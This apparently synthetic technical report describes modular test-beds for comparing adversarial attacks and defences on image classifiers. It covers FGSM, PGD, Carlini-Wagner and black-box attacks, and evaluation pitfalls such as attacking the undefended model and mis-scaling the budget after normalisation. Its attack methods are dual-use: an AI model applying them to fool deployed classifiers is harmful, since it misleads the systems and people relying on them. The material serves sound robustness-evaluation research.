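# Modular test-beds for comparing attacks and defences on image classifiers

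## Background: adversarial examples, attacks and defences

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers have proposed many methods for making such pictures (attacks) and for protecting classifiers against them (defences). To compare these methods, they build modular test-beds, software pipelines in which they can swap one attack, classifier or defence for another while keeping the rest of the experiment fixed. Comparison is difficult because an attack computes its pictures against one particular system, and those pictures may have little effect on any other.

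### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. Files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and most papers divide it by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Two other datasets are also very common, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in their survey *Adversarial Examples*: MNIST, which holds small grey images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs that researchers normally use with 1,000 classes.

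Write $x$ for the image. The layers of the network turn $x$ into one number per class, the logits $Z(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is "cat". Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the label would be the same without it. The difference between logits and probabilities still matters to an attacker, because when one logit is far above the others, the probability of that class is almost exactly 1 and small changes to the image barely affect it, while the logits still change.

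Training needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network with parameters $\theta$ does badly on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log F(x)_y$. In the example, it is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship. Training follows the gradient of the loss to adjust $\theta$ and lower the loss. Most attacks instead hold $\theta$ fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises.

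### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who found one for every image they tried in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also added random noise to MNIST digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of around 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size. Why networks have this weakness is still an open question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists several proposed explanations.

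A formal definition, in the form that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use, starts from an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly as $y$. An altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$C(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

The last condition keeps $x'$ a valid picture. The subscript $p$ says which distance applies, and three are common:

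- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only if the distance is named. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$ under $L_\infty$ for CIFAR-10, so an attack can change a colour value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. An attack that shifts all 3,072 values in an image by the full amount produces an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white produces almost the same $L_2$ distance, $\sqrt{3}$ or about 1.73. But under $L_\infty$ the single white pixel is about 32 times the budget, and under $L_0$ it counts as one changed pixel, compared with 1,024 for the first attack.

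Not every budget makes sense. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, although an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey. No distance tracks human perception well. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but use all three distances because earlier work did.

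### Threat models

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, wants and is allowed to do. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, treat the threat model as the set of conditions under which a defence offers protection, so without one it is unclear what the defence protects against. This report covers attacks that alter only the images given to a trained classifier, not attacks that tamper with its training data.

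An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has the harder task of producing a particular wrong label $t$, so that $C(x') = t$.

A white-box attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most the classifier's outputs. The term "black-box" covers many different situations, and Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, prefer to classify attacks by the information they use: gradients, the scores for all classes, the final label alone, or training data from which the attacker can build a stand-in model.

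### Attacks

The simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the step. The reasoning starts with a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of $n$ inputs moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight, and the weights have average size $m$, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about $96m$, from changes too small to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of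 their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection. Under $L_\infty$ it clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and may restart from several. Repeating the step makes the attack stronger. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% accuracy, Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD at the same budget. These last two figures are robust accuracies, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget, so they depend on the attack as well as the classifier.

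The Carlini-Wagner attack asks a different question. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for a mistake inside it, whereas Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change that produces the target label $t$. In its $L_2$ form the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

over changes $\delta$ that leave a valid picture. The function $f$ is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than $t$, and drops to zero when $t$ catches up. Raising $\kappa$ above zero makes the search push on until $t$ leads by that margin. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too small, the image hardly changes and the attack fails; if it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needed. A binary search finds a value near the smallest that works. In their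 tests Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, so up to 200,000 steps for one image where FGSM takes one.

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities output by a first. It cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" introduced attacks to overcome this defence, and they succeeded on every image.

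An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can estimate the gradient by changing each input value slightly and measuring how the scores change, but a single gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes more than 3,000 queries. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues does not estimate the gradient. Its $L_\infty$ version starts from random vertical stripes, recolours a randomly placed square by as much as the perturbation budget allows, and keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. On ImageNet it needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier comparable attack, though *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that its performance varies considerably between architectures and datasets.

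An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't measure how far the top class's score is ahead of the others. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only the label. It starts from an image of pure noise that the classifier already labels differently from the original image, then takes small random steps towards the original and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. On three ImageNet networks, it ended with smaller changes to the image than the Carlini-Wagner attack did at its default settings. Those settings probably explain the result, since an attacker with access to gradients could ignore them and run the Boundary Attack too.

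### Transfer from one model to another

An attacker with no access to the target model can still make adversarial examples on their own model, and these often fool the target too. Szegedy and colleagues tested the examples from each of their MNIST networks on all the others. Examples from a network with two layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time; in the opposite direction the figure was 6.6%. The rates were higher for other pairs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) trained a substitute on the answers to 800 queries, made adversarial examples on the substitute, and sent them to commercial classifiers. Amazon's misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

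*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of adversarial examples that transfer from one model to another ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. One set of measurements by Mądry and colleagues is particularly relevant to test-beds. They tested a CIFAR-10 network, hardened by a method described next, that scored 87.3% on clean images. Seven-step PGD against the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% on examples made by attacking a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had received only ordinary training. The attack, the budget and the network under test were the same in all three cases, and only the attack target, meaning the system whose gradients the attack used, changed.

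### Defences

A defence turns a base classifier, which has no protection, into a defended classifier, which is the whole system a user would face. Most defences belong to one of three families.

Adversarial training changes the parameters. The network learns from adversarial examples that an attack makes afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

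The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The trained network's robustness depends on how well the attack solves the inner problem. A CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples had 95.1% accuracy against FGSM, better than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% against PGD. It had overfitted to one weak attack. Training on PGD examples gave 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight points compared with ordinary training. These results date from 2017 and were described as far from satisfactory in the paper that reported them.

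The second family of defences transforms the image before it reaches the network and leaves the network itself unchanged. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) includes two such transformations, JPEG compression and smoothing. A more elaborate version is the "reformer" in a defence called MagNet, which passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, in the hope of removing the adversarial part. *ManiGen* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) reports that this works well only on simple images.

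The third type of defence, detection, rejects images that look suspicious instead of labelling them. MagNet also has a detector, to catch changes too large for its reformer to remove.

Any of these defences can appear to work when it has failed. Gradient masking hides or distorts the gradients that an attack follows without removing the adversarial examples. A transformation that rounds values does this almost automatically, because the gradient of a rounding step is zero nearly everywhere. Masking can also happen by accident. When Mądry and colleagues tested their hardened MNIST network under $L_2$, PGD found no adversarial examples even at $\varepsilon = 4.5$, which is enough to change which digit a person would read. The Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile. Mądry and colleagues suspect that the network's first layer had learned to threshold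 the pixels. One purpose of adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, is to get past such obstacles.

### Why researchers built shared test-beds

Three of the papers above report attacks on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues report an error rate of 87.15% under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, on images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. Mądry and colleagues report an accuracy of 32.7% under FGSM at 8/255, on a much larger network. Carlini and Wagner attack a network with only 80% accuracy before the attack, and report how much the images had to be changed for the attack to succeed. These results cannot be used to rank the networks or the attacks, because the models, perturbation budgets, data preparation and metrics differ.

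Differences in code make results even harder to compare. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) observe in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that high accuracy under attack may mean that the model is robust or only that the attack was weakly implemented. Their CleverHans library provides standard attack code to address this problem. *Foolbox* (2017) added a common measure, the smallest change that fools each model. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) says both tools were created because results were hard to compare, and adds that the strength of adversarial training depends on the source of its examples.

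Papernot and colleagues also promise that, with their code, high accuracy does correspond to a robust model. That promise is too strong, because correct code can still attack the wrong target, as with the 86.0% above. CleverHans also leaves the datasets and their preparation to its users, so two laboratories can run the same attack on different images. To keep the data and its preparation fixed as well, they need a pipeline that covers the whole experiment, such as the one Liu and colleagues built from four modules: data preparation, attack, classifier and defence.

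## The four modules and the path of an image through them

Liu and colleagues built their test-bed to compare their own attack, ManiGen, with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack module holds one of these two methods, and the defence module holds either MagNet or an adversarially trained network. An experimenter can swap the method in either module without changing the rest of the test-bed. The pre-processing and classification modules change only with the dataset, which is MNIST, CIFAR-10 or STL10, whose photographs are larger at 96 × 96 pixels.

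### One photograph, module by module

Suppose the test-bed starts with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat. The pre-processing module receives it as 3,072 integers and a label. The module scales the integers to real numbers between 0 and 1 and assigns the photograph to either the training images or the test images. Suppose this one becomes a test image. The module also uses the training images to train an autoencoder that compresses a CIFAR-10 picture to 256 numbers. This autoencoder is used only by the ManiGen attack, even though the module prepares data for the whole test-bed.

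The attack module receives the scaled photograph $x$ and its label. ManiGen searches for an altered picture $x'$ that is close to $x$ in its pixels but that the autoencoder, written $AE$, rebuilds very differently:

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|AE(x') - AE(x)\|_2 \ge d$$

Liu and colleagues assume that a picture like this will also get a different label from the classifier. ManiGen needs no gradients from the classifier because its search uses those of the autoencoder.

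ManiGen keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 by altering a stretched version of the pixel values and mapping the result back with the tanh function. The paper's formula uses the ordinary arctangent where it should use the inverse hyperbolic tangent, so a white pixel that the attack leaves unchanged would come out at 0.83 instead of 1. This is almost certainly a misprint. Nicolae and colleagues give the correct version of the same transformation in their account of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

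The attack module sends each candidate picture to the classification module and uses the output to refine the next one. That output depends on the attack. ManiGen receives a single bit, right or wrong. Carlini-Wagner receives the ten logits and, because it works by gradient descent, must also be able to differentiate them with respect to the pixels. Both attacks run for the same preset number of iterations, and the attack module then passes on the final picture as the adversarial example.

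The finished image then goes to the defence module once. MagNet either rejects it or cleans it up and classifies the result, while the adversarially trained network labels it directly. Finally, the test-bed records whether the defence succeeded. The attack receives no feedback from the defence, so it cannot adjust to what the defence does.

Liu and colleagues knew this. They write that they did not consider an adaptive attack on MagNet, for practical purposes in a black-box setting. This reason isn't convincing, because an outsider can query only the deployed system. If MagNet protects that system, every answer has already passed through MagNet, and the attacker would not have access to the undefended classifier. ManiGen also needs only one bit per query, which MagNet could supply as easily as the bare classifier could, with a rejection counting as a failed attempt.

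### The line that sets the attack target

The whole experiment fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
train, test = preprocess(images)
base        = train_classifier(train)
defended    = apply_defence(base, train)

target      = base                 # the attack target

for x, y in test:
    x_adv = x
    repeat N times:
        answer = target(x_adv)     # right/wrong, logits or gradients
        x_adv  = attack_step(x, x_adv, y, answer)
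    record(defended(x_adv), y)
```

The line `target = base` sends every query in the loop to the undefended classifier. The defended classifier runs only in the last line, on replayed examples, after the attack has finished. If the experimenter writes `target = defended` instead, the same attack with the same number of steps runs against the system that a user would face.

In real code, the change can take more than one line. MagNet sometimes returns a rejection instead of the logits the attack needs, and some defences have no useful gradient, so `attack_step` may need rewriting too. Having the right target is necessary for an attack to be adaptive, but not sufficient.

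The pseudocode has two places where a classifier goes, the target and the system that gets the score. That gives four possible experiments:

| Attack target | Classifier scored | What the robust accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | The base classifier under direct attack |
| Base | Defended | How the defended classifier copes with replayed examples |
| Defended | Defended | The defended classifier under direct attack |
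| Defended | Base | Transfer in the opposite direction |

Either of the two middle rows can easily be reported as "accuracy with the defence", but their values can differ widely. Mądry and colleagues measured 86.0% and 50.0% for their hardened network.

Leaving the target at `base` is understandable because it saves computing. With two attacks and three datasets, Liu and colleagues had to make only six sets of adversarial examples, and could then test the undefended classifier, MagNet and the adversarially trained network on each set. Attacking each system separately would have taken eighteen sets, which is a lot of extra computing for a slow attack like Carlini-Wagner.

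An earlier test-bed from the same group did not have this problem. *ZK-GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) used three modules, for pre-processing, attack and defence. The undefended network was one of seven interchangeable classifiers in the defence module, and the paper describes white-box attacks that evaluate the "classifier under test", which could be any of the seven. Moving the undefended network into a fourth module looks tidier in a diagram, but it also permanently paired the attack with that network.

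The newer library *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), built for studying how a defence against one risk affects other risks, connects the modules in the same way in its short usage example. The code runs PGD against `model` and stores the altered images. It then produces `defended_model` by adversarial training and computes that model's accuracy on the stored images. The example is a demonstration of the interface, not an experiment, but people copy usage examples. To attack the defended model directly, a user would have to run PGD again with `defended_model` as its first argument.

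Automatic checks are unlikely to catch the use of the wrong classifier as the target. Amulet has a test that stops the build if a new defence lacks the standard entry point for its type. But the base and defended classifiers have the same interface by design, so that one can replace the other. The program accepts either as the target and prints a plausible number either way.

### VCR-Bench: the target as a setting

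*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of target an explicit mode. It tests classifiers of video instead of still images, with 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. The framework decodes a video file into an array of numbers and picks short clips from it by a fixed rule. If the experiment includes a defence, the defence transforms the clips before the resizing, cropping and normalisation that the particular network needs. The network returns logits for each clip, and the framework combines them into one label for the video.

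In adaptive mode, the attack queries the defended classifier until it meets a stopping condition or runs out of queries. In non-adaptive mode, it queries the original classifier without the defence. The final score comes from the defended classifier in both modes, so adaptive mode corresponds to the third row of the table above and non-adaptive mode to the second. "Adaptive" has a weaker meaning here than usual, because the attack targets the defended classifier but has not necessarily been redesigned around the defence.

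Plinskiy and colleagues say that they report adaptive results whenever a defence is differentiable or they can approximate its gradient, and otherwise mark the setting as non-adaptive. This is a good rule, but their table of results by defence has no such marks, so readers can't tell which kind of result they are looking at. For example, against an attack by Korhonen and You, robust accuracy averaged over all models is 9.2% with no defence and 58.0% with a defence that rotates the frames. That is an impressive gain if the attack was working against the rotated frames, but if it was working against the undefended networks, the gain might only show that rotation spoils a pattern computed for upright frames. Against an iterated version of FGSM, the same defence raises accuracy only from 5.2% to 14.0%.

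A contributor adds a classifier by implementing the class `BaseVideoClassifier`, an attack by implementing `BaseVideoAttack`, and a defence by implementing `BaseDefense`. The contributor then puts the code in the matching package and writes a preset, a small configuration file that the framework uses to find the new component. Some attacks need computation in advance; ManiGen, for example, has to train its autoencoder. VCR-Bench provides a separate preparation hook for these attacks, which seems a better place for such work than the pre-processing module.

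Four types of configuration describe an experiment:

- Shared defaults set the benchmark's common behaviour.
- Local settings hold the file paths of one machine, so that these stay out of the experiment files.
- Component presets each describe a single dataset, model, attack, defence or metric.
- A run preset defines one complete experiment.

Each run then logs the data subset, the model, attack and defence presets, the random seed, the clip-sampling settings, the perturbation budget, the metric values and execution details. The main experiments use a fixed set of 100 videos from Kinetics-400, a standard dataset of human action clips, with the seed set to 42 and white-box attacks limited to 8/255 under $L_\infty$. Someone repeating a run therefore has most of what they need, but the paper does not list the attack mode as a separate logged setting, and it can affect the result far more than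 the seed.

Plinskiy and colleagues also admit that some combinations of model, attack and defence may be incompatible. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that an attack that follows gradients can't do so through a defence that has none. The three lists allow 4,200 combinations of one classifier, one attack and one defence, and a shared interface guarantees only that the parts' inputs and outputs have the right form.

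### Where earlier libraries put the defence

The modular design is older than both test-beds. The first libraries mostly avoided the wrong-target problem because they had no separate component for a defence.

Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) describe *AdversariaLib* as the first open-source library for testing learning algorithms against targeted attacks. One of its modules contains the attacks, another handles datasets and classifiers, and a third stores results and logs. Its main script follows a setup file to split the data, train and attack each classifier, and save the results. A hardened classifier was added to the list like any other, so the script would attack it directly. Corona and colleagues state the principle explicitly: "the attack strongly depends on the targeted classifier".

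AdversariaLib could also attack a surrogate, a stand-in classifier trained on labels that the real target had assigned. The surrogate was part of the threat model, used to simulate an attacker with limited knowledge rather than to save computing time.

CleverHans, the library of Papernot and colleagues, reduces the design to two main classes, `Model` and `Attack`. An `Attack` takes a `Model` and an input and returns an adversarial example. The library puts defences among the training functions, on the grounds that every defence proposed so far worked by changing how the model learns. This was no longer true by version 2.1.0, since MagNet leaves the network's training unchanged. The arrangement was still useful because a defended network was also a `Model`, so any attack in the library could be run on it.

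*Foolbox* divides the experiment into smaller parts by making the criterion for success and the distance measure exchangeable as well. A user can define success as any wrong label, one particular label, or the correct label dropping out of the top few. `CompositeModel` combines the predictions of one model with the gradients of another, so an attack can check its progress against a defended classifier that has no usable gradient while taking its direction from the base classifier. `PrecomputedImagesAttack` tests a model on altered images that came from somewhere else. This form of replay has its own name, so a reader who sees it in a list of attacks knows that the images were replayed.

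The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) of Nicolae and colleagues instead puts the defence inside the classifier. Users can give a classifier object a list of defences when they create it, and the object applies them to the input one after another. When an attack requests a gradient, ART computes it back through the defence, or approximates it if the defence is not differentiable. Each attack targets the object in its `classifier` attribute, so adding an input transformation to that object changes the target automatically, and an experimenter is unlikely to attack the base classifier by mistake. This design does not guarantee that the approximated gradient is accurate.

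ART is still in wide use. The *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page on pepy.tech lists about 1.9 million total downloads, and the latest version it shows is 1.20.1, from July 2025. The US standards agency NIST originally built its own platform, Dioptra, to measure attacks on image classifiers, according to SC Magazine's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. Dioptra users compose experiments from modules in a single text file, according to the catalogue entry *Dioptra Test Platform*. A type system helps plugins work together, and automatic snapshots let others repeat the run. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) offers more than 50 attacks and 28 defence modules, and adds a check for gradient masking before the compute-heavy attacks begin.

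### What separation buys, and what it assumes

The main advantage of all these designs is that an experimenter can change one factor at a time. If two runs use the same images, classifier, budget and number of steps and differ only in the attack, the attack explains the difference in score. Separate modules also save a lot of work. VCR-Bench needs only 54 pieces of code for its 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences, and a researcher who adds an eleventh defence can test it with every existing classifier and attack.

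*LSTAR Framework* (2024), a master's thesis from the University of Washington, says that results are hard to replicate or extend because some researchers use common frameworks while others build their own. A shared test-bed helps if people also report which version they used. Libraries number their versions differently. In CleverHans, a bug fix that alters benchmark results raises the first part of the version number, so results with the same first part should be comparable. In Foolbox, a change that affects results may raise only the second part, so both parts have to match. Modules with the same name may also differ between libraries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 one variant of PGD scored 90.9% for optimality in one library and 26% in ART.

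Changing one factor at a time carries an assumption, however, which is that the factors don't interact. Write $A(a,d)$ for the robust accuracy of a classifier with defence $d$ under attack $a$. It is always possible to split this into

$$A(a,d) = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_d + \gamma_{ad},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_a$ is the average effect of the attack, $\beta_d$ is the average effect of the defence, and $\gamma_{ad}$ is whatever remains for that particular pair. If the $\gamma$ terms are small, a defence that does well against one attack will do about as well against the others, relative to its rivals, and a single attack is enough to rank them all.

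With adversarial examples, the $\gamma$ terms can be enormous. The 2019 experiments of Liu and colleagues include two MNIST networks, one trained on FGSM examples and one on PGD examples:

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on FGSM examples | 98.79% | 9.73% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 97.60% | 95.60% |

The first network is 1.2 points better than the second under FGSM but 86 points worse under PGD, so an experimenter who used only FGSM would conclude that the first was slightly better. The attack and defence modules are not independent, because adversarial training uses an attack to generate its training examples.

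Interactions can also affect more than accuracy. Waheed and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training can make a model leak more about its training data and treat groups of people less equally. They looked at eleven libraries and found none that could test for such side effects across different risks.

A fair comparison of defences would fix the attack procedure, the budget and the number of steps, then run the search again for each defended classifier, so each would be tested on different altered images. An adversarial example is the output of a search against one system, so replaying it against other systems doesn't test them against the search itself. The assumption also explains why replaying examples can seem carefully controlled, since every defence is tested on exactly the same altered images.

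## Pre-processing: scaling, resizing and where the budget is measured

A tester has to know where to measure the perturbation budget to hold it fixed, because a photograph takes several numerical forms before it reaches the network. It starts as a file, becomes a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, often shrinks to a smaller grid, and ends up as numbers that can be negative. The same alteration can have a different size in each form, so a budget of 8/255 is ambiguous unless the tester says which form it applies to.

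A test-bed can run each operation before the attack, where it processes only the clean image and the attacker alters the result, or inside the attack target, where it also processes everything the attacker sends. The threat model should determine the choice, so any operation the real system would apply to a submitted image belongs inside the target. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a complete pipeline as a sensor, a pre-processing module and a classifier, and argues that the more realistic attacker has access to the input of the pre-processing module. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) notes that earlier black-box work typically used no pre-processing.

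### Decoding, resizing and cropping

Decoding, which turns a PNG or JPEG file into pixels, can safely come before the attack because the attacks discussed here alter pixel values, not the bytes of a file. If the test-bed saves its adversarial examples as JPEG files and reloads them for scoring, the compression changes the pixels after the attack has finished, and some examples then fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Saving them as PNG files avoids this, because the only loss is from rounding pixel values to whole numbers.

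CIFAR-10 images are all the same size, but ImageNet photographs aren't. According to *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022), ResNet classifiers, a common family of networks, almost always resize a photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and then crop it to the central 224 × 224. Many testers resize first and attack the small image. The example in *How to Create Defenses*, a guide to HEART, a library built on ART, does the resizing in the dataset. Attacking the resized image is a legitimate experiment if the threat model gives the attacker control of the network's exact input. It doesn't test attacks on the resizing step itself or services that accept photographs of any size.

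Enlarging an image raises the same issue. An example notebook for ART, *huggingface notebook.ipynb*, enlarges 32 × 32 images sevenfold in each dimension before they reach the network. This step sits inside the classifier object, so an attack can alter only the 3,072 values of the small image. If the step came before the attack, the attacker could alter 150,528 values and draw patterns that no enlarged 32 × 32 image can contain. The $L_2$ budget would also change in meaning, because each original pixel becomes 49 identical copies. The $L_2$ distance between two images grows by a factor of $\sqrt{49} = 7$, so a budget of 0.5 on the small image corresponds to 3.5 on the large one, while an $L_\infty$ budget stays the same.

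### Scaling, normalising and the size of ε

Dividing by 255 can safely be done before or after the attack, provided that ε uses the same units as the image. Nicolae and colleagues stress that the choice of ε depends on the data range. For example, FGSM in their library, ART, used ε = 0.3 by default. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, that is more than 76 of the 255 brightness levels. If they range from 0 to 255, it is less than a third of one level, so rounding the image would erase the attack and any classifier would look robust.

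Normalising is where mistakes are hardest to notice. Most networks expect each colour channel to have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, so the pipeline subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. If $z$ is the normalised version of $x$, then

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad z' - z = \frac{x' - x}{\sigma}, \qquad \varepsilon_z = \frac{\varepsilon_x}{\sigma}.$$

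Normalisation divides a pixel change by the channel's standard deviation, while the mean cancels out. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. For a channel with a standard deviation near 0.247, that budget is 0.031 / 0.247, or about 0.127, in normalised units. A tester who normalises the images first and then runs the attack with ε = 0.031 allows a pixel change of only 0.031 × 0.247, which is about 0.0078, or 2/255, a quarter of the intended budget. A colour value of 120 can then range only from 118 to 122, instead of from 112 to 128.

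The output does not show this error. Accuracy on clean images stays the same and the classifier still misclassifies some of the attacked images, but the reported robust accuracy is too high.

The mistake also distorts comparisons between classifiers, because networks differ in their normalisation. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) calls this step heuristic and notes that some networks take inputs between 0 and 1, and others between −1 and 1 or −3 and 3. The ART notebook *expectation over transformation classification rotation.ipynb* uses a mean and divisor of 0.5 for the InceptionV3 network, whereas the usual divisors for ImageNet networks are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for the red, green and blue channels.

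| Divisor σ | Correct ε after normalising | Pixel budget if the tester uses 8/255 after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (InceptionV3) | 0.063 | 4/255 |
| 0.247 (CIFAR-10) | 0.127 | 2.0/255 |
| 0.229 (ImageNet, red) | 0.137 | 1.8/255 |

If a test-bed normalises in its data module and then applies one fixed ε to every network, InceptionV3 would be exposed to pixel changes more than twice as large as those for a network with the usual ImageNet divisors. It would probably look less robust for that reason alone. The three ImageNet divisors also differ slightly, so no single ε in normalised units gives an equal pixel budget in all three channels. Only $L_0$ budgets are unaffected, because rescaling a pixel doesn't affect whether it has changed.

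### Normalisation inside ART's classifier object

ART avoids the conversion by making normalisation part of the classifier. A user passes the mean and standard deviation, which should come from the training images, through an argument called `preprocessing`:

```
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=network, loss=loss,
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0, 1),             # range of the attacker's image
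    preprocessing=(mean, std),      # subtract, then divide
)
attack = FastGradientMethod(classifier, eps=8/255)
```

The attack passes this object an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The object subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ and runs the network. When the attack needs a gradient with respect to the original pixels, the object applies the chain rule, dividing the gradient with respect to the normalised input by $\sigma$. The attack then takes its step, enforces the budget ε and clips the result, all in pixel units, so ε stays the same for networks with different normalisation constants.

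Dividing the gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the direction in which FGSM moves each pixel under $L_\infty$ doesn't depend on where normalisation takes place. Misplacing the normalisation step affects only how far the pixels move and where they stop.

An example in HEART's documentation moves even the division by 255 into the classifier object, by setting `clip_values=(0, 255)` and `preprocessing=(0.0, 255)`. A budget of 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale is therefore entered as ε = 8. Foolbox takes a mean and standard deviation in much the same way as ART. *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet*, a tutorial for the SecML library, also puts the normaliser in the classifier object, noting that normalising in the data loader would prevent the user from enforcing the limits in the original image space.

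Armory, a test-bed that runs on ART, supplies every dataset in one fixed format that an experiment can't change, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. From version 0.12, any further preparation goes inside the model. This separation works well for exchangeable parts because the fixed format makes it easier to measure the perturbation and to compare attacks and defences.

With all of these tools, the classifier object can still normalise images that the data loader has already normalised. This error is easy to catch because it also lowers accuracy on clean images.

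### Clipping and rounding to a valid image

An attack should clip the image after every step, using limits in the same units as the image. Without clipping, it can use colours brighter than white, and its success rate then includes images that nobody could submit. Clipping only at the end can make the success rate too low, because the search may have relied on impossible values that the final clip removes.

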